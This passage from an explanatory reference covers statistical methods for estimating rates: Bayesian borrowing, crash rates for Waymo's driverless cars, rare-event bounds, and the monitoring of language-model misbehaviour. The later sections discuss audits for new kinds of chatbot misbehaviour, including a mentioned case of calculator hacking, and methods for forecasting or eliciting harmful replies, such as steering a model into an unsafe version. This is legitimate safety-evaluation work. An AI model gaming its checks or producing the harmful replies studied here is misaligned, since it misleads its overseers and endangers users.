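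An analyst who makes the vague part as wide as possible to be cautious can end up relying almost entirely on the forecast, an effect statisticians call Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the vague part has a variance of 10^100 and the informative part keeps all the weight, however large the conflict.

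A common recommendation is to give the vague part the information of a single observation. This avoids the paradox, but Ratta and colleagues show that even this weak prior can bias the comparison when the conflict is very large, and that the result then also depends on where the vague part is centred. They recommend making the vague part wide and giving the informative part a much lower starting weight. In the table, a mean of 10,000 with a starting weight of 0.12 gives the same final weight as a mean of 100 with a starting weight of 0.9.

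This works mathematically, but the starting weight no longer represents the analyst's confidence in the forecast. A vague part that covers realistic values is easier to choose for misbehaviour rates, because developers usually know the rates of many other behaviours. In this example, any mean from 100 to 1,000 gives an estimate of 36 to 38.

Making the starting weight uncertain does not solve the problem. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing* that the weight's prior affects the estimated rate only through its average. A uniform prior on the weight, for instance, gives the same estimate as fixing the weight at 0.5.

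### When borrowing changes the conclusion

Zhou and colleagues also show that borrowing can turn a non-significant result into a significant one. In their constructed example, 43.5% of the control group and 46.6% of the treatment group respond, and the ordinary comparison gives a p-value of 0.105. Earlier controls had a response rate of 40%, so borrowing from them lowers the estimated control rate and makes the treatment look better. The result becomes significant at the 5% level under three mixture methods, two of which adjust the weight based on the data.

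Relevant extra evidence should sometimes move a result across the threshold. But here the result crossed because of a 3.5-point gap between the old and new control groups, and the methods did not stop borrowing despite that gap. In monitoring, a forecast that is somewhat too low can delay an alarm in the same way.

Their remedy, WOW, adds a check before any borrowing. It calculates WAIC, the estimate of predictive accuracy that the UK AI Security Institute also uses, once with the earlier data at full weight and once without them. If the earlier data worsen predictions for the new control group, the analyst ignores them. Otherwise, the analyst continues with a mixture prior.

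Zhou and colleagues simulated trials with 600 earlier controls, who had a response rate of 30%, and a treatment that raised the response rate by 10 percentage points. The table shows how often a trial detected the benefit. The borrowing method is SAM, a mixture prior that gives the earlier controls less weight the more they conflict with the new trial's controls.

| True response rate of new controls | No borrowing | SAM | SAM with the WOW check |
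|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 72% | 53% | 64% |
| 30% | 68% | 93% | 92% |
| 44% | 65% | 51% | 53% |

When old and new controls matched, borrowing helped greatly and the check barely reduced that benefit. When they differed, the check recovered part of the loss at 22% but very little at 44%, and not borrowing would have been better in both cases. A moderate conflict is particularly difficult because it is large enough to bias the result but too small to detect. Menssen and colleagues likewise found, in simulations of animal cancer studies, that mixture priors only partly protected against a shift in the control rate.

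### Borrowing and false alarms

Another objection comes from a 2020 analysis by Annette Kopp-Schneider and others, cited by Weru and colleagues, which found that no borrowing method can improve error rates in every situation. Borrowing can increase power, the probability of detecting a real effect, but only by allowing more false positives in some situations. If a regulator strictly limits false positives in every situation, the gain in power generally disappears.

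The simulated gains in the table are consistent with this, because Zhou and colleagues set each method's threshold to give 5% false positives in a specific setting, not at every possible response rate of the controls.

A monitoring example shows why the gain disappears. Suppose a team checks 20,000 turns and wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 10 per 100,000, with a false-alarm probability below 5% when the rate is exactly 10. At that rate, the probability of five or more events is 5.3% and the probability of six or more is 1.7%, so the team must wait for six events. If the true rate is 35, it will then raise the alarm about 70% of the time. A forecast can't improve on this, because it could only change the number of events that triggers the alarm, and the false-alarm limit has already fixed that number.

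Defenders of borrowing reply that the limit is the wrong standard. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, explains that the false-positive rate under borrowing depends on how well the earlier data match the new trial. It can fall below the usual 2.5% when they match and rise far above it when they do not. A strict limit applies to the worst case, which usually occurs at values that the earlier data make improbable. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports the statistician Frank Harrell's related argument that a decision-maker needs to know how probable it is that a treatment works given the results, not how often errors would occur in the long run if it does not work.

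This reply is convincing if the prior fairly summarises the evidence. But the company that benefits from a favourable conclusion often supplies the prior, and a developer forecasting its own model's misbehaviour has a similar conflict of interest. Outsiders can rely on a limit on false positives or missed problems without trusting the prior. Without such a limit, they need other ways to check how the company chose the prior.

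### What the FDA asks for

The draft guidance takes a middle position. It allows a company and the regulator to agree on a design without the usual limit on false positives, particularly when the prior includes outside data. It also advises against using the increase in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows, because that measure assumes no effect while the prior assumes one. In return, FDA asks the company to do the following before the trial:

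- specify the prior in full, and justify both the sources used and the sources left out, including evidence that suggests the drug may not work;
- explain how it will discount the earlier data, and why by that amount;
- state how many patients the prior is worth, across the plausible range of results;
- simulate the trial under different degrees of prior-data conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect;
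- plan analyses with other reasonable priors.

After the trial, the company should report any prior-data conflict and show the results with different degrees of borrowing. If the discount depends on the data, the company should also recalculate how much the prior contributed, because a robust mixture can give the prior substantial weight before the trial and almost none after it.

These recommendations are not legal requirements, and the guidance does not recommend a particular method. According to the guidance, a fixed power prior is simple but may perform worse when the earlier and new data conflict, and the main difficulty with a mixture prior is choosing the weights. Borrowing has supported approvals, including the agency's 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria to prevent a recurring bowel infection. The main analysis for Rebyota formally included data from an earlier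 trial.

The FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March. It appears not to have published a final version by early December.

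## Driverless cars: sharing evidence between cities and software versions

A company that runs driverless taxis regularly enters new cities and replaces its driving software. Each time, it needs an expected crash rate before the cars have driven any miles under the new conditions, and a rule for how quickly to revise that rate as they drive. The obvious starting point is the record from earlier cities and software versions, so this is another case for partial pooling, with cities and versions as the groups.

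Cars are easier to monitor than chatbots in one way. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes, so nobody has to rely on a judge to find them. But calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which companies do not have to report. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate crash rates for the other fleets, so all the examples below use Waymo's data.

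### Credibility weights in insurance

Insurers have a similar problem when they set a premium for a customer with a short claims record. Credibility theory, as the textbook chapter OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains, combines the customer's own record with data on others. Hans Bühlmann published a formula for the weights in 1967, and in 1970 he and Erwin Straub extended it to customers with different amounts of exposure, such as miles driven. The weight on a group's own rate is

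Z = m / (m + K), where K = σ²/τ².

Here m is the group's exposure, σ² is the variance of the observed rate over one unit of exposure, and τ² is the between-group variance. This is the weight w from the general shrinkage formula, with a sampling variance of σ²/m. K is the prior weight in miles. For a city where the cars have driven K miles, the estimate gives equal weight to the city's own record and the common rate.

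*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) calculated these weights for 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The cars drove an estimated 116 million miles in that time. Rates are per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Raw rate | Weight on own rate | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
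| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin has by far the highest raw rate but only 7 million miles, so its weighted rate ends up level with those of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

These weights are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. If counting noise were the only source of error, Austin's 74 crashes would give its rate a standard error of about 12%. For that case, Jang derives the approximate weight Z = Nτ²/(Nτ² + 1), where N is the number of crashes and τ is the between-city spread on the log scale. With the spread of 0.38 from Jang's main model, Austin's weight would be 0.91 instead of 0.12.

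The two figures differ because Jang estimated σ² from the variation between quarters and software versions within each city, and this variation was much larger than counting noise. If crash rates really change that much from quarter to quarter, the low weights are right, because a city's past then predicts its next few months poorly. But if the variation comes from wrong mileage figures for individual quarters and versions, the low weights discard good local evidence.

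### Separate effects for cities and software

The credibility formula assumes that each city has one stable rate. A software release can change the rate overnight, so Jang's main model includes the version as well:

- crashes ~ Poisson(λ × miles)
- log λ = β₀ + covariates + city effect + version effect + city-version interaction

The covariates are six features of the driving conditions, such as the density of intersections and the share of driving at night. The interaction allows a version to do well in one city and badly in another, as might happen if engineers developed it mainly on Phoenix's streets and then released it in San Francisco. The city, version and interaction effects each come from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own spread. The spreads for cities and versions have half-normal priors with scale 0.5, and the interaction's has scale 0.3. Jang first tried the common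 default of 1, but the forecasts for new cities then ranged over several orders of magnitude.

To test the model, Jang left out one city at a time, fitted the model to the other three and calculated the log-probability of the omitted city's crash count. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| City left out | One common rate | Partial pooling | Partial pooling with learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
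| San Francisco | −17.0 | −6.6 | −7.0 |
| Phoenix | −86.9 | −5.8 | −6.0 |
| Los Angeles | −13.4 | −7.6 | −7.4 |
| Austin | −15.9 | −8.2 | −9.8 |
| Total | −133.2 | −28.2 | −30.2 |

Jang's abstract says partial pooling beat no pooling, but the model it beat used a single common rate, which is complete pooling. Partial pooling scored better mainly because it allows for differences between cities, which widens its forecasts. The common-rate model's forecasts were far too narrow, especially for Phoenix.

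Complete pooling also did badly in a much larger study of crash rates. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) estimated rates on seven classes of road where traffic volume data were incomplete. Partial pooling improved the total log score by an estimated 4,780 (standard error 225).

The last column of the table tests a model that gives more weight to evidence from similar cities. Ordinary partial pooling treats cities as exchangeable, but a new city might resemble some existing cities more than others. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and trained a neural network on their roads, population and past crashes. The network learned to give similar representations to areas with similar human crash rates. Averaging over each city's areas gave a similarity score for each pair of cities, such as 0.87 for Boston and San Francisco and 0.91 for Austin and Phoenix.

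The learned similarity did not improve the predictions, and simpler measures of similarity did no better. Jang then simulated data in which the learned similarity did determine the city effects. About a quarter of four-city tests still showed no advantage over treating the cities as exchangeable. With 40 crashes per city, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler similarity measure. Waymo has already reported crashes in more than twelve cities, but such a test also needs reliable mileage data for each city.

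### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang used the similarity model to forecast crash rates per million miles in three cities where it had no usable record. The forecasts are distributions, which Jang then updated for three invented outcomes of the first million miles.

| City | Median forecast | 95% interval | Median after 0 crashes | After 1 crash | After 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
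| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

The forecast for Miami is the least certain, so the same data changes it most. Three crashes triple its median but raise Denver's by only 80%. A large fleet drives one million miles quickly, so local evidence soon outweighs priors this wide.

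The forecasts are almost certainly too low. All three medians are close to 1, although every existing city had a rate of at least 2.9 and the overall rate was 5.6. Jang's published formula for a new city adds the intercept, the covariates and the city effect, but leaves out the version effect. For the software involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect is 1.81 on the log scale, which multiplies the rate by about 6. Including it would raise the medians to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver (calculated for this reference), in line with the existing cities.

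If Denver's true rate were 5.6, its first million miles would most likely produce five or six crashes, more than in any of Jang's three scenarios. The published forecast gives six or more crashes a probability of only 2% or 3%. An insurer or regulator would see a clear prior-data conflict and, because of the error, might blame the cars or the city even though the cars had performed as they did elsewhere.

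### An error in the miles

Waymo publishes cumulative miles for each city. To estimate each city's miles during the study period, Jang divided the growth in the total between the cities in proportion to their cumulative miles up to December 2025. This gives too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo opened its public driverless service in 2020, and too few to Los Angeles and Austin, where it started in 2023 and 2024.

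Later figures show how much the mix had changed. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and 37.9 million in Los Angeles. By June 2026, Waymo's published totals were 92.1 million and 67.1 million. In those six months, Waymo drove 29.2 million miles in Los Angeles and 23.5 million in Phoenix.

A direct estimate is possible for most of the study period. The trade site EVMagz reported the city totals up to June 2025, and Waymo published the totals up to March 2026. The next table divides Jang's 116 million miles among the cities in proportion to the miles each added between those dates.

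| City | Rate with Jang's miles | Corrected miles (millions) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 7.0 | 36.2 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 2.9 | 33.2 | 4.0 |
| Los Angeles | 7.2 | 34.4 | 5.4 |
| Austin | 10.2 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

The highest rate was 3.5 times the lowest and is now 1.7 times the lowest. Excluding counting noise, the spread between cities on the log scale falls from 0.53 to 0.22, so about five-sixths of the variance between cities came from the miles. With the shares from December 2025 to June 2026 instead, the rates range from 4.5 to 7.0 and the spread is 0.16.

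Statistical intervals would not have revealed this error, because they are calculated as if the miles were known. Jang tested totals between 100 and 130 million miles, but a wrong total changes all the rates by the same factor, so it can't create false differences between cities the way a wrong division of the miles can. A chatbot developer who estimates each user segment's traffic from last year's shares can make the same mistake.

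Correcting the miles also improves the held-out test score for one common rate from −133 to about −43, since Phoenix is no longer so unusual. Partial pooling should still do better, because San Francisco and Phoenix differ by more than counting noise can explain, but its advantage is much smaller. The original test may also have understated how well the learned similarity performs. The learned similarity treats Austin and Phoenix as the most similar pair among the four cities, but Jang's miles made their crash rates the most different. With the corrected miles, the two rates differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.5.

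With Jang's figures, a simple 95% prediction interval for a new city, calculated from the average and spread of the four log rates, runs from 0.9 to 42 crashes per million miles. The corrected figures narrow it to between 2.4 and 13. Both intervals are wide because four cities provide little information about a fifth. The corrected forecast carries about as much information as 14 crashes, so if counting noise is the main source of error, a new city's own record would outweigh it after about 2.5 million miles.

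Jang's crash counts may also include crashes with a human supervisor in the car, although the mileage covers only driverless operation. Jang kept all crashes with the automation engaged and describes no step to remove the supervised ones. Of the 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that IIHS judged serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police, 25 involved supervised driving. If the counts include such crashes and supervised testing is more common in some cities than others, the mismatch would create further false differences between cities.

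### Injury crashes in five cities

Most reported crashes are minor, and the reporting rules affect how many of them appear in the data. Crashes with a reported injury are a more stable measure but about eight times rarer. Waymo reports the rate of these crashes in each of five cities up to June 2026, and multiplying by the miles driven gives approximate counts. Rates are again per million miles, and the last two columns were calculated for this reference.

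| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Raw rate | Weight on own rate | Updated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The spread comes from comparing the observed variation with the amount that chance would produce:

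1. The common rate is 183 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67.
2. Multiplying each city's squared deviation from the common rate by its miles and adding the results gives 4.19.
3. Counting noise alone would give an average of 4 × 0.67 = 2.70, where 4 is the number of cities minus one.
4. The remaining 1.49 comes from real differences. Dividing it by 196.5 million miles gives a between-city variance of 0.0076. The divisor is the total miles minus the sum of the cities' squared miles divided by the total.
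5. The spread is the square root, 0.087, or 13% of the common rate.

For Poisson counts, K is the common crash rate divided by the variance between cities, which makes K 89 million miles here. Atlanta had seven crashes in 8.6 million miles, so its own record gets a weight of 8.6/(8.6 + 89), or 9%. Pooling lowers its estimated rate from 0.81 to 0.69 crashes per million miles and narrows the 95% interval from 0.33 to 1.67 down to 0.53 to 0.86.

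That interval is too narrow because it treats the spread as known. The five rates are compatible with any spread on the log scale from zero to about 0.6. With a spread of zero, Atlanta's estimate would equal the common rate of 0.67. With a spread of 0.6, the estimate would be 0.77 and the interval about 0.36 to 1.3. The spread therefore has a fairly small effect on the estimated rate but a larger effect on its uncertainty. A safety team should use the wider interval when deciding whether Atlanta needs attention.

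Atlanta's record also allows a very small test of shrinkage. Up to March 2026, the city had about five injury crashes in 5.4 million miles, or 0.93 per million miles. At that rate, we would expect three more over the next 3.2 million miles, compared with 2.3 at the pooled rate of about 0.72. Roughly two occurred, which is closer to the pooled prediction, as expected with shrinkage, but the difference is far too small to count as evidence.

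Local miles can replace the expectation much sooner for all reported crashes than for injury crashes. A few million miles might be enough for all reported crashes, but the estimate for injury crashes is 89 million, more than the cars had driven in any city except Phoenix. A team could therefore watch minor crashes for early signs of trouble in a new city, as long as it has evidence that they rise and fall with serious ones.

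### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own reports compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human rate of 3.77. This comparison is important to the public, but it doesn't show whether the cars behave as the company expected before release. A monitoring system that used only the human benchmark would miss a very serious deterioration. In San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71, Waymo's rate could triple from 0.67 to 2.0 and still be 70% below it.

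Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using simulations, tests and a structured argument known as a safety case. It later uses the crash data to check that process. Outsiders could make this check themselves if the public comparison included a forecast crash rate for each release, but it does not.

Data from the five cities do not support predicting Waymo's crash rate in a new city by assuming that its cars are safer than human drivers by the same percentage everywhere. Waymo's injury rate is 10% of the human benchmark in San Francisco and 35% in Los Angeles, while its actual rates vary only from 0.52 to 0.86. Both assumptions can be tested by dividing each city's squared deviation in crash count by its expected count and adding the results. The total is about 6 if all cities are assumed to have the same rate, where chance alone would give 4 on average, and 59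 if they are assumed to have the same percentage reduction. Waymo's raw rates are therefore closer to exchangeable than its rates relative to human drivers.

A possible reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 40% of injury crashes in the human benchmark but about 8% of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's are front-to-rear collisions. A city with dangerous intersections may therefore be much riskier for human drivers without being much riskier for Waymo. If so, a similarity measure trained on human crash rates, like Jang's, could group the wrong cities together.

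### Detecting the effect of new software

In Jang's fitted model, the dominant software version crashed about 14 and 16 times as often as the other two. Differences this large between versions of the same system are implausible. Waymo publishes its mileage by place but not by software version, so a version with six crashes may be very safe or may have driven very little. Any division of the miles between versions is an assumption, and an error in it can't be distinguished from an effect of the software.

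Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in software. Waymo (2025) explains that NHTSA relaxed its rules for minor crashes on 16 June 2025. Companies previously had to report any property damage, but they can now leave out some crashes that cause no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage. A version released that summer would have appeared safer than its predecessor even if it drove the same way. Injury crashes are unaffected because companies must report them under both sets of rules.

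Even with accurate counts, it takes a long time to detect a change in the rate of a rare event. Waymo combines its software versions in its safety results partly because smaller samples have less statistical power. Suppose the old version's injury rate is known to be 0.67 per million miles, and the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table shows how far the new version must drive to give an 80% chance of detecting an increase. The times assume Waymo drives about 51 million miles a quarter, as it did between April and June 2026.

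| Increase in the injury rate | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | about 14 million | less than a month |
| Rises by 50% | about 45 million | less than three months |
| Rises by 20% | about 250 million | about 15 months |

These figures assume that the whole fleet uses the new version. A cautious release starts with a few cars, which limits the harm from a bad version but delays its detection.

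Cumulative rates are a poor way to judge new software because they mix the latest version with every version before it. Waymo's cumulative rate of injury crashes fell from 0.71 per million miles through March 2026 to 0.67 through June. That change implies about 25 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, or 0.5 per million. Chance alone would produce a quarter this low about one time in 20, so the fall may be real, but better software is only one possible cause. The fleet also drove a larger share of its miles outside Phoenix and may have served different streets within each city. Running the old and new versions in the same cities during the same weeks would separate the effect of the software from these changes.

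## Failures too rare to have been observed

Waymo's cars have enough injury crashes that a large change in the rate would show within months. Deaths are far rarer, and a language model's most serious failures may not occur even once in the sample that monitors check. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on how common a failure can be, but any estimate well below that limit depends on assumptions about failures nobody has seen.

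### What a count of zero shows

Suppose a failure has probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

When no failures have been seen in n trials, the rule of three gives 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. For a chatbot with no failures in 100,000 turns, the limit is 3 per 100,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a reminder that a complication they have never had may still happen.

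Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, studied the same problem for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their main figures. The benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need

3.0 / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. That is about as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven in five cities by June 2026. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years.

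A car safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. All three figures follow from the Poisson distribution.

### How the prior affects the answer

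When monitors find no events, the gamma update adds only units of use, so the event count in the estimate comes entirely from the prior. The table shows the results after 100,000 turns without an event, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Prior | Weight in events | Posterior mean | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys, a standard default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Nearly weightless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
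| Forecast of 2 per 100,000 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

An analyst could defend any of the first three priors as assuming almost nothing, yet the means they give differ by a factor of ten. The prior with the least weight gives the most optimistic result because it concentrates its probability near zero. With 30 observed events, the three means would be within 3% of each other.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback respond to this conflict by recommending a prior that uses all the available information. They say it is better to be candid than conservative, and warn that a cautious upper limit can backfire when an analyst uses it in further calculations. Suppose a team looks for ten kinds of failure in 100,000 turns and finds none. The limit for each kind is 3 per 100,000, so the ten limits add up to 30 per 100,000. But the combined count is also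 zero, so the limit for all ten together is only 3 per 100,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also finds that combining limits from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can justify a complete prior distribution for a rate below one death per 100 million miles, and with no observed events to correct it, an arbitrary choice of prior can make an unsafe system look safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the car is safe enough.

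Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. If there have been no deaths, the worst prior has probability θ at exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Failure-free driving has the most difficulty distinguishing these two rates, because they are the highest acceptable value under the goal and the lowest unacceptable value. After n miles, the odds that the rate is at most p are

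θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

In the published example, p is the human death rate and ε is 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles. By this formula, a prior confidence of about 50% gives the same requirement as RAND's 275 million miles.

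The figure of 69 million is low because the driving only has to double the odds. Most of the confidence comes from the earlier belief that the car is probably 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting such a belief by verifying a simple backup system that can stop the car, and by checking how often similar verified systems later proved faulty. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify a belief strong enough for the reliability people want from these cars.

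Once deaths occur, the conservative method can require much more driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the distances needed for 95% confidence, given here in billions of miles.

| Prior | One death; rate at most 4.12 per billion miles | 43 deaths; rate at most 8.72 per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.15 | 6.40 |
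| Jeffreys | 0.95 | 6.33 |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 3.88 | 78.9 |

The comparison also includes classical figures of 0.24 and 4.97 billion miles. The table omits them because they match the distances needed to show only that the car is safer than human drivers, which is a weaker claim.

The conservative figures are so high because the worst prior changes after a death. The partial belief is that the rate is probably at or below ε, with no detail on how far below. Zhao and colleagues set a floor of one death per 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. At a rate of x, the probability of k deaths in n miles is proportional to x^k · e^(−nx). A car at the floor would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the rate is not that low. After a death, the worst prior therefore has all the "safe" probability at the floor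 instead of at ε.

The required distance then depends heavily on the choice of floor. Raising the floor to one death per 10^12 miles would reduce the distance required after one death from 3.88 to 2.2 billion miles, and placing the safe probability at ε would reduce it to 1.1 billion (calculated from the published formula). With 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles, the observed rate would be one-sixteenth of the limit. Ordinary methods would have accepted the car long before that, but the worst prior gives no probability to rates between ε and p, where the observed rate lies. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra distance on grounds of public safety. A company that could justify some belief about the rates in between would need less extra distance.

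The method also shows that an old version's record may be weak evidence about a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The worst prior assigns the remaining 20% of probability to the case where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is unsafe, and good results from the old version make that case more plausible.

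All these results assume that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for failures that come in clusters, and shows that in this case continued success can eventually lower confidence in the system. A system that fails many times in a row can also go many miles without failing, so a perfect record doesn't rule out clustered failures.

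### The smallest new misbehaviour that OpenAI could detect

The rule of three applies to a failure that someone has defined and looked for. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They calculated that rate as follows:

1. The audit must notice any new kind that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
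2. The total chance that a new kind at or above the threshold rate appears fewer than 10 times should be at most 5%. With up to 10 new kinds, that leaves 0.5% for each.
3. For a count to fall below 10 with a probability of only 0.5%, its expected value must be about 20.
4. With about 700,000 turns, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%.

Dividing 10 by 700,000 gives 1 in 70,000, which is half that rate, but a behaviour this common would appear fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples.

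The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least 10 times, and the only direct evidence for this is the retrospective test on calculator hacking. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise 10 to identify a new kind, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000 turns.

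The threshold is also high for a large service. At a billion turns a day, a behaviour with a rate just below it could occur about 28,000 times daily without contradicting the result. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

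A prompt that produced a safe reply once may produce a harmful one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply. Even if a test produces no harmful replies, these probabilities show which prompts were most likely to produce one.

Each prompt has some probability of producing the failure. Let p(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for one prompt in n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that log(−log p(n)) often falls linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

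As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability p of causing harm above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1 in 60. Developers could thus use a test of 1,000 prompts to anticipate a prompt that reliably causes harm after a few dozen attempts.

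Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. However, some forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50.

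Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which software can calculate without generating replies. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku generated replies and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would break this assumption. The tests also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a large service receives billions of prompts.

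### Skewed sampling

Estimating a small probability for each prompt by brute force takes thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce this number. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then generate replies with the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

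estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(reply, original model) / P(reply, unsafe version)].

Suppose half of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under that version as under the original model. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the original model would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful reply in 500 attempts.

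The researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For most requests, 1,000 replies from an unsafe version of the model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, sampling from the unsafe version required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

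This comparison provides little evidence about the very rarest replies. When harmful replies occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary sample contains only one on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which it contained none. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, far too low to check by brute-force sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely produces.

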